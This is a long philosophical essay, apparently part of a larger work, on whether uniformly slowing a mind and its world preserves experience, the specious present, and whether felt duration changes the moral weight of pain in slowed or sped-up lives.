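Slowing the world along with the person would remove the mismatch completely, but different processes need different adjustments. The time a stick takes to fall varies with 1/√g, so gravity would have to be a hundred times weaker for the fall to take ten times as long. A person slowed tenfold could then balance the 0.29-meter stick again. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, someone could be two and a half times slower than normal and balance the same sticks as at home, but normal-speed visitors would still talk too fast for them. People can also slow down the parts of the world they control, as when a friend waits a week for a reply to a letter.

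A simulated world is easier to slow, since the program can advance the world's stored time together with the person's. The BrainScaleS engineers did the reverse, giving a fast chip a fast environment. If the simulation is good enough, the slowed person receives the same inputs that a person at normal speed would receive in the real counterpart of that world. But everyone the person meets there has to run at the same slow speed, and a telephone call from outside would bring the mismatch back. The person can also do things for people outside only at the slow rate.

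In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of emulated brains, or *ems*. An em's cost is roughly proportional to its speed, so ems run at many different speeds. He thinks a faster em could most naturally control a proportionally smaller body. An em running at a thousand times human speed, a *kilo-em*, would have a body about a millimeter tall.

The proportion makes physical sense because a brain controls a limb best when it reacts on about the timescale of the limb's natural vibration. If two limbs have the same shape and material but one is a tenth as long, a vibration crosses the shorter limb in a tenth of the time, so that limb suits a brain ten times faster.

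The same scaling in reverse would give a person slowed tenfold a body 18 meters tall. The longer nerves would help, since signals traveling at their usual speed would take ten times as long to arrive, as they should in a uniform slowdown. But gravity would be ten times stronger, measured in body lengths and by the person's own clock. An 18-meter body takes only about three times as long to topple as a 1.8-meter one, so the slowed person has a third of the usual thinking time to regain their balance. A normal person can balance a stick a sixth of their height, while the giant needs one more than one and a half times its height. For a kilo-em, by contrast, Hanson notes that gravity would seem weaker and winds stronger.

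A body scaled up to match a mind slowed a thousandfold would be 1.8 kilometers tall, and its bones would carry a thousand times the usual load on each square centimeter. Changing the body therefore suits fast minds better than slow ones. Even where it works, it changes the mind's inputs and deadlines.

Slowed minds have an advantage when meeting over long distances. Hanson says that ems can meet well in virtual reality when the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to travel between the Earth and the Moon, a delay that disrupts ordinary conversation. To two people slowed tenfold, it would seem like about an eighth of a second, and they could talk comfortably.

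### Where functional roles end

Chalmers says only that functional organization "perhaps" includes interactions with external inputs and outputs. He doesn't say how far outside the system these interactions extend, which determines whether a slowed person in a normal world is an isomorph of the original.

On a *narrow* view, functional roles end at the surfaces where signals enter and leave. Pelczar puts these surfaces at the brain's sensory and motor neurons, so the body is the brain's immediate environment and the wider world is the body's environment. He argues that a brain could have both surfaces even if nothing were connected to them, just as a radio would have an antenna in a world with no other transmitters or receivers.

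By this standard, if durations matter only in proportion to one another, a uniform slowdown preserves every dependency in the brain. The slowed person is then an isomorph that receives different inputs, which soon produce different states. Chalmers's principle implies the same experience only for isomorphs in corresponding states. If it applies across speeds at all, it implies that a slowed person at a tennis match has the experience of a normal spectator at a match played at k times normal speed, with all other sensory input sped up equally. It does not imply that the slowed person has the experience of a normal spectator at the same match.

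The exact position of the surface matters too. Motor neurons make a muscle pull steadily by sending it each signal before it has relaxed from the last one. If an engineer slowed only the brain, the muscle would have time to relax between signals, and a steady pull could turn into a series of twitches. This counts as an unchanged brain in an unfamiliar environment if the boundary is at Pelczar's surfaces, but as a partial slowdown of the system inside if the boundary is at the skin.

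On a *wide* view, a state's functional role includes its relations to things outside the person. Part of what makes a state the perception of an approaching ball might be that it gets the hand to the right place before the ball arrives. No state of the slowed person does this, so the slowed person is not an isomorph of the original. Ritchie and Klein's view of computation is wide because they think a device's setting helps determine which task it performs. Someone with a wide view can still agree that a slowed person in a normal world resembles a normal person in a fast one, because the ratio between the speeds of person and world is the same.

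One drawback of wide roles is that a person can lose one without changing. On a planet with twice Earth's gravity, the shortest stick a person could balance would be 0.59 meters long instead of 0.29. An astronaut who landed there could no longer balance the shorter stick, but it would be strange to say that her mind had a new organization. A defender of wide roles could define them relative to the environment in which a mind developed. The astronaut would then keep her roles, since she could still balance the shorter stick on Earth. The slowed person could not balance it there, and so would lose theirs.

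Dreams are a reason to prefer the narrow view for experience. A dreamer can have vivid experiences while perceiving little of the world and barely acting on it. It is hard to see why a dream should be less vivid because the dreamer would cope badly with the world if awake, which counts against giving the dreamer's states wide roles based on what they would do in waking life. The wide view is more natural for skills and practical intelligence, because an ability to cope with the world depends partly on the world. A functionalist could accept both views and say that the slowed person has kept the experiences of someone in a fast world but lost many of the abilities of someone in a normal one.

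### Speed, bandwidth and extended consciousness

The narrow view assumes that a mind stops at the body's surface or earlier. Chalmers himself and the philosopher Andy Clark argued against this in 1998. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he learns. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, whereas other people would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, because we should treat a process outside the head like one inside it that does the same job.

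If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, slowing only his brain slows only part of that mind. This is harmless here because Otto will find the same entry however long he takes to look it up, so his beliefs about the museum persist as long as the writing stays legible.

Clark and Chalmers never extended this conclusion to consciousness. Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, traces their reason to two later texts. In 2008 Chalmers suggested that consciousness may need direct access to information at an extremely high bandwidth, which our connection to the environment does not provide. In 2009 Clark added that it may depend on operations so fast that, in humans, only neural processes can carry them out. He drew on Chris Eliasmith's point that because the body has mass, it passes slow signals between brain and world but blocks fast ones. Both presented this limit as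 a fact about people as they are now, and Chalmers allowed that some future system might overcome it.

Vold doubts that any version of the claim is true. If it means nothing outside the brain is fast enough, computers are a counterexample. If it means the *connection* is too slow, she points out that we see rapid changes in the world in approximately real time. If it means the brain's access to outside information is not direct enough, she replies that eyes give no more direct access to the world than the glasses in front of them.

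Her argument about vision doesn't fully support her conclusion. A television camera can send pictures to a studio in real time without being part of the studio. Neurons send signals back and forth many times a second, but seeing a tree involves no such exchange with the tree. Clark and Chalmers could say that consciousness requires fast signaling in both directions.

She has a better point about unconscious processes, which may need speed and bandwidth as much as conscious ones do. An experienced driver, for example, makes quick adjustments without being aware of them. If a slow connection keeps the world out of consciousness, Clark and Chalmers have to explain why it doesn't also keep Otto's notebook out of his mind. Clark answers that a stored belief, unlike a changing experience, doesn't need rebuilding from moment to moment. This seems reasonable for Otto's belief about the museum, but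 it doesn't cover the driver's quick adjustments.

Vold also denies that speed matters in principle. The parts of a wristwatch move at different speeds, and the watch works as long as each part does its job at the right time. To show that consciousness could extend, she imagines an *iCog*, a device worn behind the ear that replaces some damaged neurons and communicates with the rest of the brain through a wire. She adds that the device could itself be a clump of living neurons connected by a long axon, and that speed could not then be relevant.

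That conclusion is hasty. An axon that conducts at 10 meters per second takes 10 milliseconds to carry a signal 10 centimeters, a delay long enough to change what a neuron with a 2-millisecond window detects. A metal wire of the same length would take about a nanosecond, so the silicon version of the iCog might fit into the brain better than the living one. Vold's own condition about the right time is the correct test, and it concerns relative timing.

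This makes the bandwidth argument awkward for a slowed mind. If a person slowed a thousandfold had an implant connecting their brain to an ordinary computer, a reply that takes a fifth of a second would take 0.2 milliseconds by the person's own clock, less than the duration of a normal spike. The link would also carry a thousand times as much information per second of the person's time as it would for someone at normal speed. If consciousness stayed inside the head only because connections to the outside are slow and low in bandwidth, slowing the person down could let it spread into the computer. The computer would then be one of the mind's components, so a slowdown that left it running at normal speed would not have been uniform.

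## The specious present in slowed and sped-up computations

If a person and their whole world slow down together, the person still meets every deadline, but the physical processes behind each of their experiences take longer. This could matter for experiences of change. When a doorbell goes "ding-dong", people hear the second note follow the first, which seems to require an experience that includes both. The strict present has no duration, but people seem to experience a short stretch of time all at once. William James popularized the name *specious present* for this stretch.

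Suppose a person's specious present lasts half a second and includes a doorbell's ding and the dong that follows 300 milliseconds later. If a computer runs the person and the doorbell a thousand times slower, the physical basis of that present lasts 500 seconds, and the dong comes 300 seconds after the ding. It is not obvious whether the person still experiences that present as lasting half a second.

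Half a second is one of many estimates of how long the specious present lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present* reports figures from Galen Strawson's roughly 300 milliseconds to James's 12 seconds. Barry Dainton tentatively suggests half a second or less, and Michael Lockwood a second or a second and a half. Ernst Pöppel argues for 2 to 3 seconds, partly because people can accurately reproduce intervals up to about that length and spontaneously group metronome clicks within about 2.5 seconds. The entry questions whether these results measure how much change people experience directly. It suggests clapping three times, a second apart, and asking whether you are still directly aware of the first clap when you hear the third.

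"Half a second" can also mean either how long an experience takes by the clock or how much time it seems to contain. The encyclopedia writes *seconds\** for the latter, and notes that seconds and seconds* usually agree closely enough that the distinction is unnecessary. It matters for a slowed mind, whose present takes 500 seconds but might still contain half a second*.

### Snapshots and retentions

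The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) defines the *cinematic model* as the view that experience is a series of snapshots, none of which contains motion or succession. On this view, the person hears the ding and later hears the dong, and something else, such as memory, explains why they say they heard one follow the other. If each snapshot takes 25 milliseconds, twenty fill the half second. After the slowdown, the same twenty fill 500 seconds. Each snapshot lasts longer, but its content includes no duration that could change.

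A film shown at one frame every 42 seconds would no longer seem to move, because its audience still runs at normal speed. A slowed cinematic mind has no audience inside it watching its snapshots at normal speed, so the film example doesn't show that the mind would lose its impression of motion.

The cinematic model has a bigger problem with people at normal speed. A patient known as L.M. lost the ability to see motion. Tea looked frozen to her as she poured it, and people were suddenly in a new place without her having seen them move. A cinematic theorist, who holds that nobody experiences motion directly, has to explain how her experience differs from everyone else's.

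On the *retentional model*, a brief state represents a longer stretch of time. When the dong sounds, a single state presents the dong as happening now and the ding as just past. Edmund Husserl called this awareness of the just-past *retention*. In C. D. Broad's later version, the ding is still present to the mind, but less so than the dong. Philosophers often put Michael Tye in this group, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness* describes his view as partly akin to the model's main rival.

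Many retentionalists accept what the philosopher Izchak Miller calls the *principle of simultaneous awareness*: to be aware of a succession, one must be aware of it at a single moment. Otherwise, they think, a person would experience a ding and then experience a dong, but would not experience the dong following the ding.

The slowdown seems harmless on this model because a state's duration need not affect what it represents, just as a sentence about a century can be shorter than a sentence about a minute. The realizing state does take time, since neurons must fire. If it takes 20 milliseconds in the original person, it takes 20 seconds in the slowed one, but it can still represent a ding followed 300 milliseconds later by a dong.

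Event-driven simulations pose a harder problem for retentionalists. There may be no physical moment when the computer holds up-to-date states both for the neurons that retain the ding and for those that register the dong. If Miller's principle requires *physical* simultaneity, such a simulation might never hear one note follow another, even if it ran faster than a brain. If the retention and the new note only have to belong to the same simulated instant, the simulation meets the requirement as well as a brain does. Retentionalists probably need to tolerate small timing differences anyway, because activity spread across several centimeters of cortex is not exactly simultaneous either.

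### Experiences that unfold in time

On the *extensional model*, which Dainton and Ian Phillips defend, an experience takes as long as the stretch of time it presents. The experience of the doorbell has an early part in which the ding sounds and a later part in which the dong sounds. Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, starts from the thought that time is special, because an experience of a long note itself lasts a long time, whereas an experience of a red tomato is not itself red. You can easily say which of two knocks at your door gave you the longer experience, but it makes no sense to ask which of two shapes gave you the squarer one.

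Phillips defends what he calls the *naive view*, that the temporal structure of an experience matches the temporal structure its objects appear to have. He agrees with the retentionalists that a succession of experiences is not enough for an experience of succession. He therefore treats stretches of experience lasting about half a second as more fundamental than the moments within them. What a batsman experiences at an instant is then a fact about the longer experience of the ball's flight to which that instant belongs. *Temporal Experiences and Their Parts* develops an objection to extensionalism, whose advocates hold that a whole experience is more than a succession of its parts.

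Putting the whole first also makes the present depend on the future. *Experience and Time* argues that this is implausible, and a slowdown makes the objection more vivid. A hundred seconds after the slowed ding, an engineer could decide whether to let the dong sound. On Phillips's view, that decision would help to settle what the person was experiencing before the engineer made it.

An extensionalist can reply that many facts about a moment depend on what comes later. Whether a runner is now on the first mile of a completed marathon depends on the other 25, but finishing the race does not change anything that happened in the first mile, so there is no suggestion of backward causation. It is still odd to treat a sound in someone's experience like the first mile of a marathon, since one would expect the sound to be whatever it is while it is going on. The same oddity arises at normal speed,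 but it lasts only a fraction of a second.

### Half a second or 500

The slowed person's experience of the doorbell takes 500 seconds by the laboratory clock. An extensionalist who says that experiences last as long as the events they present has to decide whether to use that clock.

Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, cites John Foster's claim that an experience lasts exactly as long in real time as the period it presents. If real time means clock time, the slowed person experiences 500 seconds where the original experienced half a second. The two would then have the same functional organization but different experiences, so Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance would be false for changes of speed.

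There is a decent argument for this. A retentionalist needs a state to represent half a second, but an extensionalist can say that an experience presents a duration just by lasting that long. When a singer holds a long note, the experience of the note seems to last as long as the note does. If experienced duration is just the duration of the experience, it is natural to measure it like any other duration. Phillips accepts that if people experience an event as lasting two seconds, the experience itself must last two seconds.

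But he doubts that people experience durations in this absolute way. In his view, they experience how long events last compared with one another and with their own stream of thought. If a note lasts as long as three passing thoughts, so does the experience of the note, and this remains true after a uniform slowdown. The naive view then holds at any speed, and so does organizational invariance, at least for experienced duration.

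Phillips and the philosopher Christopher Peacocke disagree about Speeded-Up Earth, an imaginary planet where everything happens twice as fast as on Earth. Phillips thinks that Oscar, who lives on Earth, and Fast Oscar, his counterpart on the faster planet, have identical experiences of duration, while Peacocke uses the example to argue that these experiences differ. Phillips reports that Chalmers, replying to Peacocke in 2013, sympathized with the view that temporal experience involves representing relative times, not absolute ones. This suggests how Chalmers would answer the question about duration that his 1995 discussion of speed left open, but it does not address his worry that a change of speed might invert colors.

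Phillips argues against the view that we experience durations as absolute. A climber falls for one second and reports that the fall seemed to take far longer, perhaps ten seconds. If she experienced it as lasting ten seconds in the absolute sense, and experiences match the durations they present, her experience of falling would have to continue for nine seconds after she hit the ground, when she might be unconscious. Peacocke thinks we perceive durations without perceiving them in any particular unit, but the 'problem remains because the duration the climber perceived would still measure ten seconds, or three *heleks*, a Hebrew unit of 3⅓ seconds.

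Phillips recommends the naive view partly because it fits what people find when they reflect on their experience. A slowed person who reflects on the doorbell will judge that it lasted about half a second, because a uniform slowdown preserves all their judgments. On the clock-time version, that judgment is wrong by a factor of a thousand. If introspection is accurate only at the usual human speed, its accuracy there is hard to explain, since people would make the same judgments at any other speed.

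The relative version has a drawback. Phillips mentions that Geoffrey Lee urged him to think harder about minds that speed up gradually without losing consciousness. Suppose a note is playing when the whole world, listener included, suddenly doubles in speed. The two halves of the note seem equally long, but by an outside clock the first took twice as long as the second. An extensionalist who uses only relative durations has to say that the two halves of the *experience* are also equally long. That is coherent, but it makes the duration of an experience less like the duration of a thunderstorm. Even if experience obviously has temporal properties, as Phillips says, its length in seconds can't be one of the obvious ones.

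### Lee's case against extensionalism

Lee argues that the durations of experiences don't match the apparent durations of events even at normal speed. In a typical experiment on the *oddball effect*, people see a series of black circles, each lasting 1,050 milliseconds, with one red circle among them. The red circle seems to last as long as the black ones when it lasts only 800 milliseconds. If experiences match the durations they present, it seems that the experience of the red circle has to last 250 milliseconds longer than the circle itself. All later experiences would then start late, and after forty red circles they would lag ten seconds behind events.

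Phillips replies that repetition may shorten the experiences of the black circles, in which case the experience of the red circle needs no extra time. Or the red experience could be slightly stretched and the black ones slightly compressed, so that the differences roughly cancel. He also doubts that the viewer is misperceiving anything, because a tilted coin can look elliptical to someone who sees that it is round. These replies avoid the ten-second lag, but the naive view then relies on guesses about how long each experience lasts.

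In *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience*, Lee argues more generally that extensionalism conflicts with how the brain represents time, and that the evidence supports an *atomic* view, on which temporal experiences have no temporal structure of their own. A simple motion detector shows how this could be true. A neuron receives signals from two neighboring spots in the visual field, and the signal from the left spot is delayed by an extra 50 milliseconds. The neuron fires when both signals arrive together, as they do when something moves from left to right in 50 milliseconds. The resulting spike carries information about a movement, but it isn't divided into an earlier part for the left spot and a later part for the right one. If experiences of motion depend on states like this, they need not unfold as the motion does.

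An extensionalist can answer that one spike is not an experience, and that seeing a ball cross a field involves many such spikes in the order of the ball's positions. So the detector does not refute extensionalism, but it shows that a system can represent a change without going through a matching change, which removes one reason to think that experience *must* be extended.

Atomic experiences may take a short time to occur, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this brings Lee closer to extensionalism than someone who thinks they are strictly momentary. Unlike Lee, an extensionalist uses the shorter experiences within an experience to explain how it presents change. Lee can therefore say that a slowdown would lengthen the experience of the doorbell without lengthening the interval that the person hears between the notes.

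### What makes a state represent one second

If the slowdown changes what the slowed person's states represent, Lee and the retentionalists cannot say that the person's experience stays the same. Suppose a brain state, S, normally occurs when a note has lasted one second.

S might represent one second because of its role inside the system. It occurs after the state that represents half a second and before the state that represents two seconds. Someone trying to tap a finger for as long as the note lasted uses S to decide when to stop. A uniform slowdown preserves these roles, but they determine only ratios. S must represent twice the duration that the half-second state represents, but the roles would fit equally well if S represented 1,000 seconds and the other state 500. An account based on internal roles therefore leads to the relative contents that Phillips and Chalmers favor.

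Alternatively, S might represent one second because one-second intervals in the world normally cause it. Fast Oscar's S would then represent half a second, and S would represent a thousand seconds in someone who had always lived in a world slowed a thousandfold. If what an experience is like depends on what it represents, all three could have different experiences.

That is hard to believe of a person whose world slowed down this morning. Until today, one-second notes caused S, and now thousand-second notes cause it. If the person's history determines the normal cause, S still represents one second for now, but after enough years in the slowed world it might come to represent a thousand. The person's experience of a note would then gradually change even though their organization and speed stayed the same. It seems better to say that external causes determine whether the judgment "that lasted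 a second" is true, and that the internal role determines what the experience is like.

An event-driven simulation raises another difficulty for the external account. Because its computing time varies, the causes of S share only one duration, which is one second of *simulated* time. If anything outside the simulated person makes S represent a particular duration, it is the stored time rather than the time on the laboratory clock.

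### Windows of almost half a second

Some illusions show that later events can affect how people experience earlier ones. In the *cutaneous rabbit*, which Phillips uses as an example, an experimenter quickly taps a person's wrist five times, then taps five times 10 centimeters up the arm and five times 10 centimeters beyond that. The person feels taps hopping evenly up the arm, so the second tap seems to land a little above the wrist, even though the taps that displace it come later. If the experimenter delivers only the first five taps, the person feels all of them at the wrist.

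Dainton explains this by saying that the brain waits for the later taps before it produces any experience. Rick Grush thinks the person briefly feels the second tap at the wrist, then forgets it and has a revised experience. Phillips thinks neither the delay nor the revision is necessary, because the basic unit of experience is the whole series of taps, and there is no separate fact about how the second tap feels.

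In 2020 Michael Herzog, Leila Drissi-Daoudi and Adrien Doerig discussed a visual effect that lasts up to about 450 milliseconds. Viewers see a vertical line, then further lines on both sides of it that look like two streams moving outward. If the first line has a small sideways offset between its upper and lower halves, viewers see the offset in a stream, even though its lines are straight. If a later line has the opposite offset, the two offsets cancel out, and viewers can't report them separately.

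When offsets appeared at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, viewers combined the first two but not the third. Closeness in time can't explain this, because the third came only 160 milliseconds after the second. Herzog and colleagues conclude that the brain collects information unconsciously during a window of time, then produces a conscious percept and begins a new window.

If the window is a process in the viewer's brain and opens with the first offset, changes of speed should have these effects:

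| Change | Window | Offsets appear at | Which combine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 ms | 0, 330, 490 ms | First two |
| Viewer and display a thousand times slower | 450 s | 0, 330, 490 s | First two |
| Only the viewer a thousand times slower | 450 s | 0, 330, 490 ms | All three |
| Only the viewer a thousand times faster | 0.45 ms | 0, 330, 490 ms | None |

Only the first row describes an experiment. Fever could provide a modest test of the other rows. If the window's processes have a Q₁₀ of 2, a fever of 1.5 °C should shorten the window from 450 to about 405 milliseconds.

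The result is good evidence that vision combines some features in separate windows, but it doesn't measure the specious present. On Herzog and colleagues' account, the conscious percept comes after the window, so it could be much shorter than 450 milliseconds and still represent everything the window contained. That fits retentionalism. Phillips could reply that the window is one of his basic stretches of experience, and Grush could say that viewers experience each offset and then forget it. Viewers reported the direction of an offset, not how long anything seemed to last, so their reports don't show whether experience takes as long as the window.

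### Felt time without a process in time

Two recent theories explain the felt present in terms of a system's state at one moment. According to integrated information theory, an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects that a system specifies in its current state. Comolatti and colleagues propose that some of these structures feel like flowing time. Someone hearing the fourth note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony still experiences the first three as slipping away from the present. The moment containing the last two notes lies within the moment containing all four, and overlapping moments have an order.

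Comolatti and colleagues find the same pattern in a row of seven simulated units. Each unit influences its neighbor on one side with a weight of 0.6 and its neighbor on the other with a weight of 0.1, and this asymmetry gives the causal structure a direction. They conjecture that similar rows of neurons underlie the experience of time. If so, the feeling of flow would come from the neurons' connections and state.

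In 2015, Tononi and Christof Koch had described the stream of consciousness as a succession of snapshots, each covering about a hundred milliseconds, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies as cinematic. Comolatti and colleagues put succession inside each snapshot, so their account is closer to a retentional one.

If the theory's finest units slow down with everything else, the person should feel the same flow of time. A partial slowdown could change the experience. In the seven-unit model, sensory signals reach the row of units through a separate array that delays them, so different units can receive notes from different times. Suppose the array can hold half a second of sound and keeps its normal speed while the music and the row slow a thousandfold. Notes that were 150 milliseconds apart are now 150 seconds apart, so the array can no longer hold two at once. Time would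 still seem to flow, as it does for people in silence, but the person would hear isolated notes instead of a melody.

In *The emergence of subjective temporality*, Bellingrath (2024) argues that the present gets its felt width from a system's model of itself. On his *self-simulational theory*, physical time "does not extend in the subjective sense", so a system can't perceive the width of its present and has to infer it. At each moment of physical time, it simulates how things were for it just before and how they will be just after. Extensionalists would reject the theory's starting point, since they think experience itself extends through physical time.

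Bellingrath cites several links between self-modeling and the sense of time. For example, people who count their own heartbeats more accurately are also better at reproducing durations, and brain imaging implicates a region called the insula in both modeling oneself and judging time. These correlations fit his theory, but they would also fit a theory in which the body simply provides a useful clock.

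If the theory is right, a uniform slowdown should preserve the width of the present, because the slowed system makes the same inferences from the same states. But the width could change if the body doesn't slow too. If an engineer slowed a person's brain a thousandfold but left their heart at 60 beats a minute, the heart would beat a thousand times during each second of the brain's own time. A self-model that relied on those beats might then infer a present of a different width.

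## Felt duration and the amount of experience in a slowed life

Suppose a person has a headache for an hour. If a computer runs the same person, in the same surroundings, a thousand times slower, the headache lasts a thousand hours, or about six weeks. Every moment may feel just as it did in the original. Does the slowed person have the same amount of pain, or a thousand times as much?

Let E(t) be the intensity of the original pain at time t, and let the headache last from 0 to T. If the amount of pain is its intensity added up over clock time, the original person has

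∫₀ᵀ E(t) dt

The slowed person's pain at time t has intensity E(t/k) and lasts until kT, which gives

∫₀ᵏᵀ E(t/k) dt = k ∫₀ᵀ E(s) ds

If a person's life is slowed by a factor of k, adding up the intensity of their pain over ordinary clock time gives k times as much pain. Adding it up over the time on a clock that slows with the person gives the original amount. The same holds for pleasure, so when experience is measured by ordinary clock time, slowing a good life makes it better and slowing a bad life makes it worse.

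### The upload and the falling mug

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky favor the other measure. They imagine an *upload*, a program that reproduces a scanned brain, running a thousand times faster than the brain did. *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik, 2011) quotes their example, in which the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while a dropped coffee mug falls. One second outside is 17 minutes for the upload. If a court sentenced it to four years in prison, it would serve 4,000 years of its own time if the court counted calendar years, but only a day and a half of calendar time if the court counted the upload's own years.

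Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that when the duration of an experience matters morally in its own right, subjective duration is what counts. They don't argue for this principle.

They use "subjective time" to mean something closer to how much of its life a mind gets through than to how long anything feels. A stimulant can make someone's thoughts race, so that more time seems to have gone by, but they think the drug probably leaves the brain's basic computations at their usual speed. If everything around the upload also ran a thousand times faster, nothing, including the mug, would seem slow to it, yet it would still live through 17 minutes of its life every second.

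### Felt and judged duration

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen doubts that subjective duration matters in itself to how good or bad an experience is. He distinguishes *judged duration*, which is how long someone believes an experience lasted, from *felt duration*, which is how long it seems to last while they have it. Someone in pain for six minutes who always believes it was five is no better off for the mistake, so if either kind matters in itself, it is felt duration.

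Psychologists have mostly studied judged duration. Some also ask people how fast time seems to pass, and for sounds of up to half a minute the answers are unrelated to estimates of how long the sounds lasted. This suggests that the felt speed of time is separate from judged duration, but reports of it are hard to interpret, because people often say that time flew when they have only looked at a clock and found it later than they thought.

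*Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman, 2007) reports an experiment in which people fell 31 meters into a net while looking at a device that tested how fast they could see. They later judged their own falls to have lasted 36 percent longer than other people's, but they showed no sign on the test of seeing in finer temporal detail. They may only have remembered the fall as longer.

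If every process in a mind slows by the same factor and its inputs slow to match, all its judgments stay the same, including those of duration. Felt duration is less straightforward. Mogensen points out that a mind running at its normal pace presumably feels time as neither fast nor slow, whether it belongs to a person, a hummingbird or a fast upload. He therefore looks for whatever changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and asks whether its normal level differs between minds.

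### Thoughts and quanta

Felt duration may depend on the pace of thought. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Valtteri Arstila and Phillips think people are aware of how long outside events last relative to their own mental activity, so events seem to slow down when thoughts speed up. Phillips compares this to seeing the length of a stick only in relation to other things. He thinks people are directly aware of their thoughts, while Arstila thinks they notice the change in pace indirectly, for instance from how often they can shift attention during an event. Buckley (2014) reports in *Slow time perception can be learned* that both reject the rival explanations that the senses record more data or that memory stores it more densely.

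Carla Merino-Rajme proposes instead that experience comes in discrete *quanta*, each presenting one specious present, and that people feel whatever fits into one quantum as taking one unit of time. On her view, the felt duration of a longer event is roughly the number of quanta they experience it as taking up. Mogensen thinks the number of quanta could matter even if nobody is aware of it. He cites an experiment in which electrical stimulation sped up or slowed the brain's alpha rhythm, a suspected source of such units, and participants' estimates of duration rose or fell accordingly. Those estimates were judgments, so the link with felt duration is indirect.

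Suppose someone with an hour-long headache normally has one thought and ten quanta per second.

| Change | Clock time | Thoughts during the headache | Quanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| Person and surroundings ten times slower | 10 hours | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| Only the thoughts ten times slower | 1 hour | 360 | 36,000 |
| Only the quanta ten times slower | 1 hour | 3,600 | 3,600 |

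Both accounts imply that the uniform slowdown preserves felt duration, but they disagree about the two partial slowdowns. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, an essay replying to a 2023 version of Mogensen's paper, favors the account based on the pace of thought. It argues that if quanta could speed up experience without the rest of the mind speeding up, a person could experience a conversation before having it. More quanta for the same thoughts would only make experience finer-grained.

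### Does felt duration make pain worse?

Mogensen finds both accounts plausible but thinks neither gives felt duration any importance of its own. If your thoughts race while your head hurts, the pain is not worse for that reason alone. The thoughts might make it worse indirectly, by drawing attention to it or adding dread, but then the pain is worse because it is more intense.

Counting quanta looks more promising, since a quantum of pain could be the unit of pain. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience would have no such units. If we counted each unbroken stretch of its experience as one quantum, eight hours of unbroken pain would be no worse for it than one second.

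He considers two other reasons why the number of quanta might matter. More quanta could capture brief peaks of pain that fewer would blur together. Suppose a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8, and its badness is the square of its intensity. Someone who feels each level suffers an average badness of (4 + 64)/2 = 34, whereas someone who feels only the average intensity of 5 suffers 25. If the pain is steady, the extra quanta make no such difference.

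Pain might also come in short bursts with unnoticed gaps between them. If each burst lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, packing the bursts together could multiply the total time in pain by at most

1 + y/x

With bursts of 40 milliseconds and gaps of 10, the limit is a factor of 1.25. An upload's pain could be a million times worse per hour than a person's in this way only if people were conscious for a millionth of their waking lives. The explanation still relies on clock time, because the pain gets worse by filling more of the hour.

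In the comments on Mogensen's summary, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Michael St. Jules suggests that the bursts might be instantaneous. Their total clock time would then be zero however many there were, and counting them would be the only sensible measure. Mogensen finds the objection interesting, but suspects that it reflects a general oddity about things that exist but have no size.

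All these cases involve partial changes, in which thoughts or quanta change pace relative to something else. A uniform slowdown also slows whatever produces the pain. So one can agree with Mogensen that racing thoughts don't make a headache worse and still think the slowed headache contains no more pain than the original.

### Lee on the missing unit

Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, starts from a choice between two one-hour periods of equally intense pain. Just before one of them, someone will uniformly double the speed of your brain. Lee thinks common sense recommends the hour at normal speed, because the speeded-up hour would be just like two ordinary hours of pain.

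This suggests that stretches of experience have a *phenomenal duration*, an intrinsic length that is part of what they are like. Lee denies that phenomenal duration exists. A single metric for the whole stream of experience should stretch everything in it together. But when an unexpected sound seems to last longer than it does, a light flickering at the same time does not seem to flicker more slowly. Lee's atomic view, on which experiences of change have no temporal structure of their own, also leaves nothing for the metric to measure. Each atomic experience can present a duration, but a series of them has no felt length beyond how long it seems in retrospect.

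Lee also thinks the flow of information could not supply the missing unit. One could measure it by how improbable the perceived scene was, by the size of the brain's representation, by how finely the senses resolve events, or by the number of events that serve as cues to time. None of these measures follows felt time closely. Closing your eyes cuts off much information without making time speed up. Hearing has a finer temporal resolution than vision, but time does not pass more slowly in what we hear. A creature might also take in plenty of information and have no sense of duration. The brain may use information flow as a clock, but Lee thinks the flow would then be a cause of felt duration, not felt duration itself.

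Comparisons between species show how much the choice of unit matters. By a scaling rule that Tomasik quotes, a mouse's heart beats about three times as fast as a cat's, but by a theoretical estimate he also cites, a mouse's neurons fire only about 1.4 times as fast. He doubts that heartbeats measure the pace of experience and is unsure about firing rates. Mogensen similarly worries that comparing the amount of thought across very different minds might be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

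Two runs of the same life avoid this problem because both contain the same number of thoughts, spikes, or any other unit that belongs to the life itself. The remaining dispute is whether to count those units or the hours they take.

Five minutes of steady pain match fifteen minutes of the same pain moment for moment, if we pair minute t of the shorter pain with minute 3t of the longer. Lee assumes that clock duration is not part of what an experience is like, and concludes that the two pains do not differ intrinsically as experiences, though he admits that this is hard to accept. How long a pain seems in retrospect is a poor substitute for the amount of pain, because persuading someone afterwards that a pain was short does not seem to make it less bad. If Lee is right, most moral theories have a problem, because they tell us to weigh quantities of pleasure and pain.

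One could accept Lee's premise without going that far. A straight desert road may look the same at every point whether it is five miles long or fifteen, but the longer one still contains more road.

### Simone's recorded life

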